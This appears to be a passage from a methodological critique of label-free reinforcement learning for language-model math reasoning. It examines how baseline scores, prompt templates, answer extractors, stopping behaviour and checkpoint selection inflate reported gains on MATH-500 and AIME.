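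The temperature explanation needs to be tested on each model, since Wu and colleagues found that greedy decoding gave the Qwen2.5 base models slightly higher scores. There is stronger evidence of a low starting score in the paper on one training example, which reports a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the same starting model, which would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9.

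In the same paper, training with only an entropy term, and no reward for correct answers, raised the model's score by 27.4 points. Wang set out to explain this result in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*. As the title indicates, the term favours more spread-out token probabilities, the opposite of what a confidence reward favours. If pushing a model in either direction raises its score by 20 points or more, the starting score may be so low that almost any change in the model's behaviour helps.

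### One model, one benchmark, five starting scores

Published starting scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B vary widely. Zuo and colleagues put its MATH-500 score before any RL at 46.7%, and Shao and colleagues put it at 49.4%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%, while *SimpleRL-Zoo* and *Absolute Zero* give 63.6% and 64.8%. All five used the same weights and the same 500 questions. With one response per question, the standard error from response sampling is at most 2.2 points, too small to explain a gap of 15 points. The template effect is large enough to produce that gap, although the papers may also differ in other settings.

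One commenter on the audit found 49% believable, because Qwen's report gives this model 55.4% on MATH with four worked examples. Chandak and colleagues replied that the official figure covers the full MATH test set, not the 500-question subset. That is true, but the score on a random sample of 500 questions would usually fall within about 4 points of the full score, and 64.3% is 9 points above 55.4%. The four-example prompt was probably not the best one for this model.

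The gains in *Spurious Rewards* depend heavily on the choice of starting score. In the table, each trained score is 49.4 plus the gain reported in the first version of the paper. (The current version reports a gain of 29.1 points for correct answers instead of 28.8.) The last two columns subtract the higher starting scores that Hochlehnert et al. and Wu et al. measured.

| Reward during training | Trained score | Gain over 49.4 | Gain over 64.3 | Gain over 72.2 |
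|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.2 | +28.8 | +13.9 | +6.0 |
| Majority vote | 75.9 | +26.5 | +11.6 | +3.7 |
| Incorrect answers | 74.0 | +24.6 | +9.7 | +1.8 |
| Random | 70.8 | +21.4 | +6.5 | −1.4 |
| Answer format only | 65.8 | +16.4 | +1.5 | −6.4 |

Measured against a starting score of 64.3%, the majority-vote gain shrinks by more than half. Against the no-template score of 72.2%, the gain is only 3.7 points, and the model trained on random rewards scores slightly below its starting point. Baobao Algorithm Notes puts the remaining gain at about 5 points, which is close to the random-reward result in the fourth column but far below the result for correct answers. Changing the starting score, however, doesn't alter the differences between rewards. Both models began from the same weights, so the majority-vote model still leads the random-reward model by 5.1 points.

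Zuo and colleagues report that the same model rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, and a low starting score explains less of this rise. Wu and colleagues, averaging over 16 responses, measured the starting model at 11.5% with the template and 18.3% without it. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured it at 20.7%. Starting from 18.3% or 20.7% instead of 12.9% reduces the gain from 27.3 points to 21.9 or 19.5, so most of the gain remains.

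A gain from training can be about as large as the loss caused by a prompt template without showing that the template explains the gain. *Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a 21.2-point gain on MATH-500 after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own confidence for only 10 or 20 steps. In the greedy test, the template lowered the same model's score by almost the same amount, 21.6 points. But the paper also reports a 21.7-point gain on Minerva Math, a set of 272 quantitative problems, where the template lowered the score by only 5.5 points. Template adaptation could explain the MATH-500 gain more easily than the Minerva Math gain, unless the paper's prompt caused additional problems.

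### Would a better set-up raise both scores?

The commenter's main objection was that the audit had only corrected one side of the comparison. A better test set-up might add the same 15 points to the trained model, leaving the gain unchanged. Let S be the starting model's score and T the trained model's score. Let A be a paper's set-up and B a better one. The audit's subtraction is then:

T(A) − S(B) = [T(B) − S(B)] − [T(B) − T(A)]

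The first bracket is the gain under the better set-up, which is what readers want to know. The second bracket is how much the better set-up would raise the trained model's score. If it would raise that score by 5 points, the subtraction understates the gain by 5 points. The reduced gains in the table are therefore only suggestive.

Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should rescore every model under one reliable set-up, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained weights had not been released. They maintained the narrower point that if changing the test settings can produce the higher score, it is unclear whether RL has improved reasoning. The commenter suggested that the audit showed the papers' evidence was insufficient, not that their conclusions were false, and Chandak and colleagues agreed.

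An equal lift is unlikely in the *Spurious Rewards* example. The increase from 49.4% to 64.3% is 14.9 points, and adding that to the majority-vote model's 75.9% would give 90.8%, well above the 82.9% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. The template results also suggest a smaller lift, since models that had already adapted to the template gained little when it was removed. But instruction tuning involves far more training than a short RL run, so the RL model's true figure could lie somewhere in between.

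In its follow-up post, the Spurious Rewards team acknowledged that different prompts lead to different starting scores, which makes the absolute numbers in different papers hard to compare. It also said that its training results held up across several prompts. This supports the claim that its trained models really differ from the starting models, but it doesn't show that training beats the best available prompt. The post links to the team's models, so other researchers may be able to rescore them.

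The best evidence on released models comes from labelled RL. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned the decoding settings for each method, two trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B besides Oat-Zero kept gains of about 12 points on MATH-500. SimpleRL-Zoo scored 76.9% and LIMR 76.5%, compared with 64.3% for the starting model. The starting model's best score may be higher, since Wu and colleagues obtained 72.2% without the template.

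Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, later rescored seven released RL models, none of them from the audited papers. They averaged 32 responses per question and used one checker and one family of prompts. Of 14 published scores, eight were higher than the new measurements and six were lower. The largest overstatement was for Open-RS3 on AIME 2024, which was originally reported at 46.7% and rescored at 30.9%. The largest understatement was 6.4 points, for an Nvidia model on AMC 2023. Tu and colleagues attribute the differences partly to sampling settings, prompt templates and benchmark versions. Their comparison shows that trained models' scores also depend on the set-up, but it doesn't measure how much each gain would change because it leaves out the starting models.

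### Tuning both models with equal effort

Using the same prompt for both models can favour the one that trained with it. On Minerva Math, for example, the chat template raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct from 21.0% to 26.5% and lowered that of the base model from 14.7% to 9.2%. The gap between the two models is 17 points with the template and 6 points without it, but neither comparison uses each model's better prompt.

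A standard set-up doesn't solve this problem on its own. In the evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B base model scored 3.3% on MATH-500, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.5%, so the set-up probably still didn't suit the base model. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing temperature and top-p separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across benchmarks. Tu and colleagues instead ask for shared decoding settings, along with equal numbers of samples and at least three seeds. Using shared settings measures what changed under one set of conditions, while tuning each model separately tests whether RL adds anything that a better prompt would not.

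To answer the second question, researchers can extend separate tuning to the prompt:

1. Set aside labelled questions that are similar to the test but appear in neither the test nor the RL training data.
2. Write one list of candidate set-ups for both models. It should include prompts with and without the chat template, with and without a clear instruction, and with and without worked examples, at several temperatures.
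3. Score both models on the set-aside questions with every candidate, using the same number of responses, and choose the best candidate for each model.
4. Run the final test once with those choices, keeping the answer extractor, the token limit and the number of responses the same for both models.

Researchers need separate questions for choosing a prompt because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose that 20 prompts are equally good and that each score has an independent standard error of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3.7 points above the true score on average. If researchers search this way on the test questions for only one model, they give that model an unfair advantage. The meaningless-text prompt's score may also be too high if the team chose the prompt by its MATH-500 score, although selection alone is unlikely to produce a gain of 19.4 points.

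Equal effort also means giving the starting model as many attempts as the trained model. Researchers often adjust a training method over many runs but test the starting model with a single default prompt. Testing 20 prompts on a few hundred questions takes little compute compared with an RL run. If researchers published every score from the prompt search, along with the trained weights and individual responses, others could check whether the search missed an obvious prompt.

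If the gain disappears in this comparison, training may still have been useful. A model that reaches 72% with almost any prompt is easier to use than one that reaches 72% only without a chat template. But in that case training made the model less sensitive to the prompt, and a paper that reports the change from 50% to 72% as better mathematical reasoning is mistaken.

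## How much of the gain is answer format and stopping on time?

Even with a good prompt, a correct answer earns credit only if the scoring program can extract it. Label-free RL can teach a model to put its answer where the program can extract it and to finish before the token limit. Both changes raise the score without improving the reasoning.

### Why a majority vote rewards a readable answer

Suppose a model reaches the correct answer, 36, in all eight responses to a question. Five responses put 36 in a box, two give it in a sentence that the extractor doesn't read, and one keeps checking its work until it hits the token limit. The extractor finds five answers, all of them 36, so those five responses get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +0.77 and −1.29. The update makes the model more likely to box its answer and finish on time, so the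 score on this question can rise from 62.5% to 100% even though the model already reached the correct answer every time.

An answer key would produce the same rewards here. When the majority answer is wrong, the two methods reward different responses, but majority voting still gives responses that state an answer more reward, on average, than responses that don't. A majority-vote reward can therefore teach format even on questions that the model gets wrong.

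This assumes that missing answers cannot win the vote. Zuo and colleagues' published pseudo-code extracts a value from each response, counts the values and rewards every response that matches the most common one. It has no separate rule for a missing answer, so the result depends on what the extractor returns when it finds nothing. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared nine extractors from public code and found five behaviours in this case: returning no value, an empty string, a fixed marker for invalid answers, a run of punctuation or the whole response.

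What the extractor returns when it finds no answer can change which responses are rewarded. Suppose four of eight responses are cut off before giving an answer, two end in 24, one in 36 and one in 18. If the extractor returns the same placeholder for every failure, the pseudo-code counts four votes for the placeholder and rewards the four unfinished responses. If it returns the whole text, each failure gets one vote because the texts differ, and 24 wins with two. The safest rule is to drop failures before the vote and give them a reward of 0.

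### What confidence rewards do to format and length

A confidence reward doesn't use an answer extractor, so it doesn't directly penalize answers that an extractor couldn't read. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Lunch* that format can still improve. They trained Qwen base models on 7,500 MATH questions with three rewards: self-certainty, negative token entropy and the average log-probability of the tokens in the response. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, although a Qwen2.5-Math model kept improving. For Qwen2.5-3B, they sorted the MATH-500 responses by answer and format.

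| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | Wrong answer, right format | Wrong answer, wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 169 | 36 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 204 | 2 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 233 | 2 |

A scorer that accepts only the right format would report 28 more correct answers at step 20, a gain of 5.6 points on 500 questions. Counting right answers in either format gives 291 before training and 289 after it, so there is no net gain in correctness. By step 40, the number of right answers had fallen to 261. (The paper's text gives 235, but that is the number of wrong answers in its own table.)

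Zhang and colleagues attribute the better format to shorter responses with fewer transitional words, such as "but", "wait" and "because". Next-token predictions are often uncertain at these words, so rewarding certainty makes the words rarer. In Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty training reduced their frequency from 0.007 to 0.004 within 20 steps. Shorter responses are more likely to reach the answer box before the length limit. The researchers think the same trend causes the later decline, because the model gives its first answer without checking it. In some runs, training collapsed and responses suddenly became far shorter.

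Instruction-tuned models gained little from these rewards. The researchers attribute this to the models' lower starting entropy, and they tested this explanation by mixing the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Mixtures with up to 15% instruction-tuned weights improved clearly, while a mixture with 20% barely improved. The result fits their explanation, but it would also fit a format explanation if adding instruction-tuned weights makes a model better at finishing and boxing its answers.

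### Easy questions with long, wrong responses

The best sign of a stopping problem in majority-vote training comes from an experiment that Zuo and colleagues ran for a different purpose. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, with a limit of 3,072 tokens per response.

| Difficulty level | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Tokens before | Tokens after |
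|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 | 71.2 | 2,339 | 624 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 76.2 | 2,125 | 614 |
| 3 | 36.3 | 76.3 | 2,121 | 672 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 58.7 | 1,775 | 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 | 39.2 | 1,751 | 985 |

The researchers note that the gain and the shortening are smaller on harder questions, and conclude that the model lacks the prior knowledge to learn from the hardest ones. That may be true of level 5, but it doesn't explain the starting scores. Before training, the model did worse on level 1 than on level 4 and wrote its longest responses to the easiest questions. After training, it scored 37 points higher on level 3 than on level 5 and generally wrote longer responses to harder questions.

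The levels average only 100 questions each, so the 6.6-point gap between levels 1 and 4 could be chance. Chance less easily explains why the starting scores show no clear decline with difficulty when the trained scores show a large one. The starting model probably often solved easy questions but failed to stop or to state its answer readably. This is an inference from the averages, but a rough calculation shows it is plausible.

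Assume that the starting model's completed responses were as long as the trained model's, that all its other responses ran to the full 3,072 tokens, and that none of those scored. On level 1, the share s of responses that hit the limit then follows from the average length:

3,072 × s + 624 × (1 − s) = 2,339, so s ≈ 0.70

If 30% of responses were complete and overall accuracy was 25.9%, about 87% of the complete responses were correct. The table shows the same calculation for every level.

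| Difficulty level | Estimated share that hit the limit | Implied accuracy of complete responses | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 87% | 71% |
| 2 | 61% | 86% | 76% |
| 3 | 60% | 92% | 76% |
| 4 | 43% | 57% | 59% |
| 5 | 37% | 35% | 39% |

The implied accuracies fall with difficulty from level 3 on, as expected, and on levels 4 and 5 they are within 4 points of the trained scores. In this scenario, learning to stop could account for nearly all of the gain. However, the assumptions are crude. For example, if complete responses to level 1 had averaged 1,000 tokens, 65% of level 1 responses would have reached the limit and the implied accuracy would be 73%. The model may also have mainly finished its responses to the questions it found easiest, which would make the implied accuracies too high.

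Researchers could settle this by counting, for each level, how many of the starting model's saved responses ended on their own, how many hit the limit and how many contained an answer that the extractor could read. If the stopping explanation is right, most failures on level 1 will be unfinished or will contain the correct answer followed by unnecessary text. Some base models go on to invent and solve another question, so an extractor that takes the last boxed answer picks up the answer to the invented question. If the model lacked the knowledge, most failures will be complete responses with a wrong answer.

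Cutting each response at its first clearly stated answer is a more informative test than raising the token limit, because a model that never stops will fill any limit. The cut would penalise a model that later corrects itself, and researchers would need to apply the same cut to both models.

The table also suggests that missing answers did not win many votes in these runs. If 70% of the level 1 responses had failed to give an answer and been assigned the same placeholder, the placeholder would have won the vote on most questions, and training would have encouraged long responses. Instead, the average length fell by nearly three quarters.

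Stopping problems affect other small base models too. When Lyu tested the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B base model with a limit of 2,048 tokens, nearly all its outputs reached the limit. The same model's grade-school math score rose by about 71 points in the Intuitor study. A tight limit can't explain every result, though. Zuo and colleagues allowed a DeepSeek reasoning model 32,768 tokens, and it still gained 17.5 points on AIME 2024.

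### Scoring the same outputs twice

Researchers can measure the effect of answer placement without any new training. Lyu generated outputs from released RL models and their starting models, then scored every output with two kinds of extractor. A harness extractor is one copied from public training or evaluation code. The fixed extractor was written for the study and accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text. If it finds no answer, it marks the response wrong for either model. The calculation is:

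reported gain = trained model's accuracy − starting model's accuracy, both with the harness extractor

fixed gain = trained model's accuracy − starting model's accuracy, both with the fixed extractor

format gain = reported gain − fixed gain

format share = format gain / reported gain

One example uses ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On a question about speed, the Qwen2.5-7B base model ended with a sentence naming option B, and its RL-trained successor put B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes gave credit to the trained model alone. Over 500 questions, five extractors gave these gains for the same pair of models and the same outputs:

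| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | box or stated answer | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The format gain is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain. The remaining 9.8 points are probably an overestimate, because the fixed extractor missed answers that the base model had written out as a full option on a separate line. The base model scored 78.4% with that extractor and 87.0% with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor. When language models instead graded the answers to a sample of 80 questions, the base and trained models both scored 90.0%.

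Lyu pooled 46 such comparisons from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, including only cases with a clearly positive reported gain. The tests were ARC-Challenge and two broad knowledge tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The reported gain averaged 22.5 points and the fixed gain 4.0, for a pooled format share of 82% (95% interval 77% to 87%). In a slightly wider set of pairs, 27% of the starting models' outputs with a readable answer contained a box, compared with 58% of the trained models' outputs with a readable answer.

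The fixed extractor could be biased, so two language models also read 2,720 of the responses, without the answer key or the name of the model that wrote each one. A third language model settled their disagreements. The format share was 77% based on these readings. Where the fixed extractor found an answer, the readings agreed with it 98.6% of the time. In about a tenth of the 2,720 responses, the language models found an answer where the fixed extractor had found none, and those answers were right more often for the trained models. The sample is too small to show whether 77% and 82% really differ, and no person has checked the readings.

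All of these models trained with correct answers as the reward, and none of the three benchmarks is a mathematics test. The method applies directly to label-free RL, but the 82% figure may not hold there. On mathematics questions with free-form answers, which are closer to the usual label-free benchmarks, Lyu found almost no format gain with the two extractors that read only boxes. Over eight comparisons on MATH-500 and GSM8K, the average reported gain with these two extractors was 9.7 points, and the fixed gain was 9.6. Both the starting and trained models already boxed about 96% of their readable answers. Three other extractors gave smaller gains than the fixed gain, so a poor extractor can also understate an improvement.

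One larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a successor trained with DAPO, was an exception even on multiple choice, with a format share of 2% (interval −19% to 20%). When told to box its answer, the 32-billion-parameter base model did so in 99% of its outputs, compared with 42% for the smaller base models. Without that instruction, the trained model boxed its answer in only 15%. Before generating these outputs, Lyu had committed to treating a format share below 40% as evidence that the main result applies only to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. One pair isn't enough to tell whether the cause is size, the training method or the base model.

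### Stating an answer at all

A format share near zero does not rule out the stopping problem. The fixed extractor marks a missing answer wrong, so if the trained model learns to finish its responses, the improvement counts as part of the fixed gain. Separating it requires one more calculation:

accuracy = share of responses with a readable answer × accuracy of those answers

In a pilot experiment in the same study, Lyu gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its RL-trained successor 500 MMLU questions, with a different prompt and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The gain was 18.0 points with the box-only extractor and 12.4 with the fixed one, so the format share was only 31%. But the share of responses with a readable answer rose from 54.8% to 75.8% after training, while accuracy among those answers barely changed, from 55.8% to 56.7%.

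Averaging over the two models splits the fixed gain into 11.8 points from stating an answer more often and 0.6 from being right more often when an answer is stated. Adding the 5.6 points of format gain gives the full 18.0. The 0.6 is rough, because the two models answered different sets of questions. Still, most of the gain that looked genuine under the fixed extractor came from stating an answer more often.

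The fixed extractor can also make a trained model look worse than it is. In a pilot on 100 questions with a Llama 3.1 8B pair, the measured score fell 19 points after RL because the trained model had started to state its answers in forms that the extractor couldn't read. Where the extractor did find an answer, the trained model was right 75.5% of the time and the starting model 73.8%. A large difference in the share of readable answers is therefore a reason to read the responses before drawing conclusions from the scores.

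These checks need only the saved responses. For each model, a paper can publish the full outputs, the reason each response ended, the share with a readable answer and the scores from at least two named extractors. Lyu recommends measuring how often the starting model gives a readable answer before any RL, since a low share is an early warning that later gains may come from format. When different extractors scored identical outputs, the highest and lowest gains were typically 15 points apart across all the model pairs, benchmarks and prompts in the study, which is more than many of the gains that label-free papers report.

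### Training on format alone

Another control is a separate RL run that rewards only format. Shao and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any response with at least one non-empty box, whatever the box contained. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 13.8 points on MATH-500 (16.4 in an earlier draft), compared with 27.1 when the reward was for matching the majority vote. On AIME 2024, it gained 10.3 points with the format reward and 15.3 with a reward for correct answers.

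The format reward thus produced about half of the majority-vote gain on MATH-500, but format's actual share of that gain could be lower or higher. A format run can change other habits too. The same researchers found that even random and incorrect rewards made this model write more Python-style reasoning, which went with higher accuracy. The format run can also miss part of the format effect. Once every response contains a box, all the rewards are equal and GRPO has no learning signal, even if the model keeps writing after the box and replaces a good answer with a bad one.

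The format-reward control works best as a minimum standard. If a label-free reward improves the same starting model no more than the format reward does with the same amount of training, its votes or confidence scores have added nothing measurable. A larger gain means that something else contributed, although that could still include better stopping.

Lyu summarises other studies in which format accounts for a larger share of the gain. In RL on a single training example, a format reward alone recovered most of the MATH-500 gain, which fits the unusually low starting score in that experiment. Du and colleagues (2026) examined their own RL runs with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Training mainly strengthened features related to formatting, such as the markers around an answer. Accuracy rose far more under a strict scorer, which accepted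 only the trained format, than under a lenient one. They also found that most of what carried over from training on GSM8K to MATH-500 was format.

Chang and colleagues (2026), also summarised by Lyu, found a similar result on questions like those used in training. Most of the gain under their strict scorer came from a narrowing gap between its scores and a lenient scorer's. By contrast, the SimpleRL models had a near-zero format gain on MATH-500 and GSM8K, where the starting models already boxed their answers. The size of the format gain seems to depend largely on how the starting model writes its answers under the chosen prompt, so researchers need to measure it for each experiment.

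### Is reliable formatting an improvement?

Reliable formatting is useful in practice. Software that calls a model needs the answer in a predictable place, and a response that stops at the token limit may give the user no answer. Shorter responses also cost less to generate, so cutting the average response to an easy question from 2,339 tokens to 624 would be worthwhile even if accuracy had not changed. A paper can fairly claim these benefits if it measures them.

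Teaching a model to box its answers and stop on time has different consequences from teaching it to reason better. A person who reads "the correct answer is B" gains nothing when the model puts B in a box. A developer can often get the same result without RL, by using a clearer instruction, a better extractor or a rule that stops generation after the answer. Once every response ends in an answer the extractor can read, further training on format can't raise the score. A model that has learned only to finish and box its answers will still fail the questions it couldn't solve before.

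## Do the stopping point and settings bring the labels back in?

Label-free RL computes its rewards without an answer key, but researchers still have to choose the learning rate, the temperature, the number of passes through the questions and the stopping point. If they base these choices on test accuracy, they are using the answer key to select the final model.

Suppose a team trains a model at four temperatures, saves 20 checkpoints from each run, scores all 80 on AIME and reports the highest score. Luck probably raised that score, but the top-scoring checkpoint may also be better than the others. The team needed the AIME answers to find it, so a user with only unlabelled questions could not have found it this way.

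### Accuracy rises, then falls

The stopping point matters because, as He et al. found, accuracy usually rises and then falls during training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tracked its scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training with correct answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell, because the model's responses to a problem increasingly agreed on a wrong answer.

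The researchers then compared five rewards, tuning the settings separately for each.

| Reward | What it favours | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | the most common final answer | gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | token distributions far from uniform | gradual decline |
| Probability | a high product of token probabilities | very short responses |
| Token-level entropy | low average entropy | repetition |
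| Trajectory-level entropy | a high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | repetition |

The formulas explain the last three failures. A product of probabilities shrinks with every token, so shorter responses earn a higher reward. If each token has probability 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response has a probability of 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes that penalty, but repeating a phrase raises the average because the repeated tokens are highly predictable.

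Majority voting and self-certainty did not collapse during one full pass of the data, about 270 steps. When the researchers combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes. Their conclusion that collapse is inevitable goes slightly further than their results, because self-certainty with a KL penalty did not collapse in their runs. However, self-certainty also improved the model less than other rewards did.

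Settings strongly affect when the collapse occurs. With majority voting, runs with 32 responses per question collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 collapsed within 220, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for the whole pass. Splitting each batch of 64 questions into single-question updates caused collapse within 20 steps, because the later updates used responses and rewards from an outdated version of the model. A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

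He and colleagues judged these settings partly by benchmark scores and by how often the majority answer was correct, both of which require labels. This strengthens their main finding, because even settings chosen with the help of labels eventually failed. In a paper that claims an improvement, though, the same procedure would favour the method.

### Wrong votes take over before the score drops

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, traced the collapse to wrong votes. They trained Qwen3 base models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with correct answers, with majority votes, and with majority votes after removing every question on which the vote was wrong. Plain majority voting improved the models and then quickly made them worse. The share of correct votes was already falling before performance dropped sharply. Removing the wrong votes, which requires the answer key,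 kept training stable, so much of the damage came from them and not just from training for too long.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) studies the period in which either the correct answer to a question or a wrong one can still prevail. When the two are about equally common among a model's responses, the winner changes from step to step, and each win makes the winning answer more probable. If the wrong answer wins several times in a row, the correct one becomes rarer. Once the correct answer stops appearing among the responses, rewards cannot bring it back.

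Lin and colleagues observed this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500. Among the questions on which the model got worse or ended up always wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of votes at the start of training and almost none in the final third. They tracked this without labels using the flip rate, the share of questions whose majority answer changes between consecutive steps. The flip rate peaked and then fell before accuracy visibly dropped. The window lasted about the first third of training on MATH-500 and closed earlier on AIME.

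Results from the same study show why researchers should report which checkpoint a score comes from. In the main results, majority-vote training raised this model's MATH-500 score from 43.9% to 52.1%. But in the question-by-question analysis at the end of training, the model had become less reliable on more than half of the questions, by 63 percentage points on average. The only group that improved contained less than 1% of the questions, so average accuracy must have fallen by more than 30 points. That is incompatible with an 8-point gain on the same measure, so the main score may come from an earlier checkpoint, or the two analyses may measure accuracy differently.

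### How much does picking the best checkpoint add?

Choosing the best of 20 equally good checkpoints inflates the score, just as choosing the best of 20 equally good prompts does. If each checkpoint has a true accuracy of 30% on AIME and the questions are equally hard, sampling 16 responses per question gives each score a standard error of 2.1 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring checkpoint will score about 1.87 × 2.1 = 3.9 points too high, and the team will report about 33.9%.

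The table gives the average overstatement in percentage points for other cases, assuming a true accuracy of 30% on AIME and 75% on MATH-500.

| Checkpoints compared | AIME, 1 response | AIME, 16 responses | MATH-500, 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 15.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 18.8 | 4.7 | 1.1 |

For the team with 80 checkpoints and 16 responses per question, the overstatement is 5.1 points. The team scores the starting model only once, which doesn't inflate that model's score, so the reported gain is too high by the full 5.1 points.

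The overstatement is smaller when accuracy rises and then falls, because only the checkpoints near the peak have a real chance of getting the highest score. If five of the 20 checkpoints are about equally good and the others are far worse, the overstatement is about 2.4 points. Scoring the selected checkpoint again with new responses removes this overstatement, but not the advantage of having used labels to find the peak, which can be much larger if the model later collapses.

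### What the test-time RL study discloses

Zuo and colleagues trained for 10 passes through MATH-500, 30 through AMC and 80 through AIME 2024. They say they based these numbers on dataset size, and later add that smaller, harder sets need more passes for enough exploration. The June 2025 version of the paper does not state the number of passes for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell by 1.4 points.

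Dataset size is a plausible explanation for the different numbers of passes. Counting repeats, the model saw 2,400 questions on AIME, 5,000 on MATH-500, and 2,490 on AMC if AMC has 83 questions, as the reported scores imply. These totals vary much less than the numbers of passes, though the MATH-500 total is about twice the other two. The stated reason does not require labels, because anyone can count a benchmark's questions without seeing the answers. The paper does not describe a search over numbers of passes, so it is unclear whether test accuracy influenced the choice.

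The study also includes failed runs on AIME 2024 with a less suitable temperature or batch size, where entropy stayed high throughout training instead of falling. These runs are useful to publish because they show that the method can fail with reasonable-looking settings. They also show that the researchers tried some settings on a benchmark that they later reported. The high entropy could have revealed the failures without labels, but the paper does not specify whether the researchers used entropy or accuracy to reject these settings.

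How the checkpoints were chosen is similarly uncertain. Zuo and colleagues list three measures that need no answer key: entropy, the majority-vote reward and the share of responses that give the most common answer. They write that these measures inform the choice of the best checkpoint, but the paper gives no rule that would let another team choose the same one.

Picking the best of 80 equally good checkpoints would add only about 5 points by luck, so it cannot explain that model's gain of 27.3 points on AIME 2024. The paper also reports the same number of passes for all models on each benchmark, and most of them improved, so the results are less likely to depend on tuning each model separately. But given the failed runs, the headline gain shows what majority-vote training can achieve with suitable settings, which a user with new, unlabelled questions might not find on the first attempt.

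### Stopping without the test labels

The simplest solution is to fix the stopping point before training, which prevents choosing it by test score. But a fixed number of steps doesn't suit every model. In the majority-vote runs of He and colleagues, the Llama 3.1 8B base model failed by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B had nearly stopped receiving correct rewards by step 200. A 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning remained stable throughout. Stopping at step 100 would be too late for the Llama model and perhaps needlessly early for the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

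If a stopping rule fixes only the number of passes, the amount of training still depends on the size of the dataset. With 64 questions per step, one pass takes 125 steps on 8,000 questions and 875 on 56,000. He et al. found that one pass through their two largest training sets led to a clear decline, but one pass through the smaller sets did not. They attribute this to the size of the datasets, but the larger sets also involved several times as many updates. A stopping rule should therefore specify the number of updates, along with the batch size and learning rate.

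A label-free signal could adapt the stopping point to each run. Each of the obvious candidates has a weakness.

| Signal | Possible warning | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote reward | approaches 1 | also approaches 1 in healthy runs on very small training sets |
| Entropy | falls very low | stayed high in the failed AIME runs |
| Response length | shrinks or grows suddenly | may miss a gradual decline |
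| Flip rate | peaks and then falls | also falls when votes settle on correct answers |

The flip rate is the most promising of these because it changes before accuracy drops. Lin and colleagues use it to reduce rewards and skip risky updates rather than to stop training. One of their rules often skips questions whose majority answer used to change but has since become dominant. That pattern is as consistent with the model settling on the correct answer as on a wrong one. The researchers acknowledge that settings tuned on one dataset may work poorly on another, so their method needs tuning for each. If that tuning relies on accuracy, the threshold depends on labels.

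He and colleagues propose another measure, the Model Collapse Step, which they define as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of majority-vote rewards that match the rewards an answer key would give, so computing the measure requires the answer key, although they describe it as needing no correct answers. They designed it to predict which models will benefit from ordinary RL, and for that purpose it used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs. As a stopping rule, it would also end training too late, because nearly all the rewards are wrong by then.

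To validate a label-free signal, researchers could record it during training on several labelled datasets and models, choose a threshold, and apply that threshold unchanged to a new model and benchmark. They would then report how much accuracy is lost by using the checkpoint the threshold selects instead of the best one. Testing the threshold on the same runs used to choose it would probably make this loss look too small.

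A small labelled validation set is more dependable. With 100 questions and 16 responses to each, the standard error from sampling responses is at most 1.25 points, which is small enough to detect a 20-point collapse but not to rank neighbouring checkpoints. Researchers can choose the checkpoint on these questions and score it once on the test set. The method then uses 100 labels, which the paper should count as supervision.

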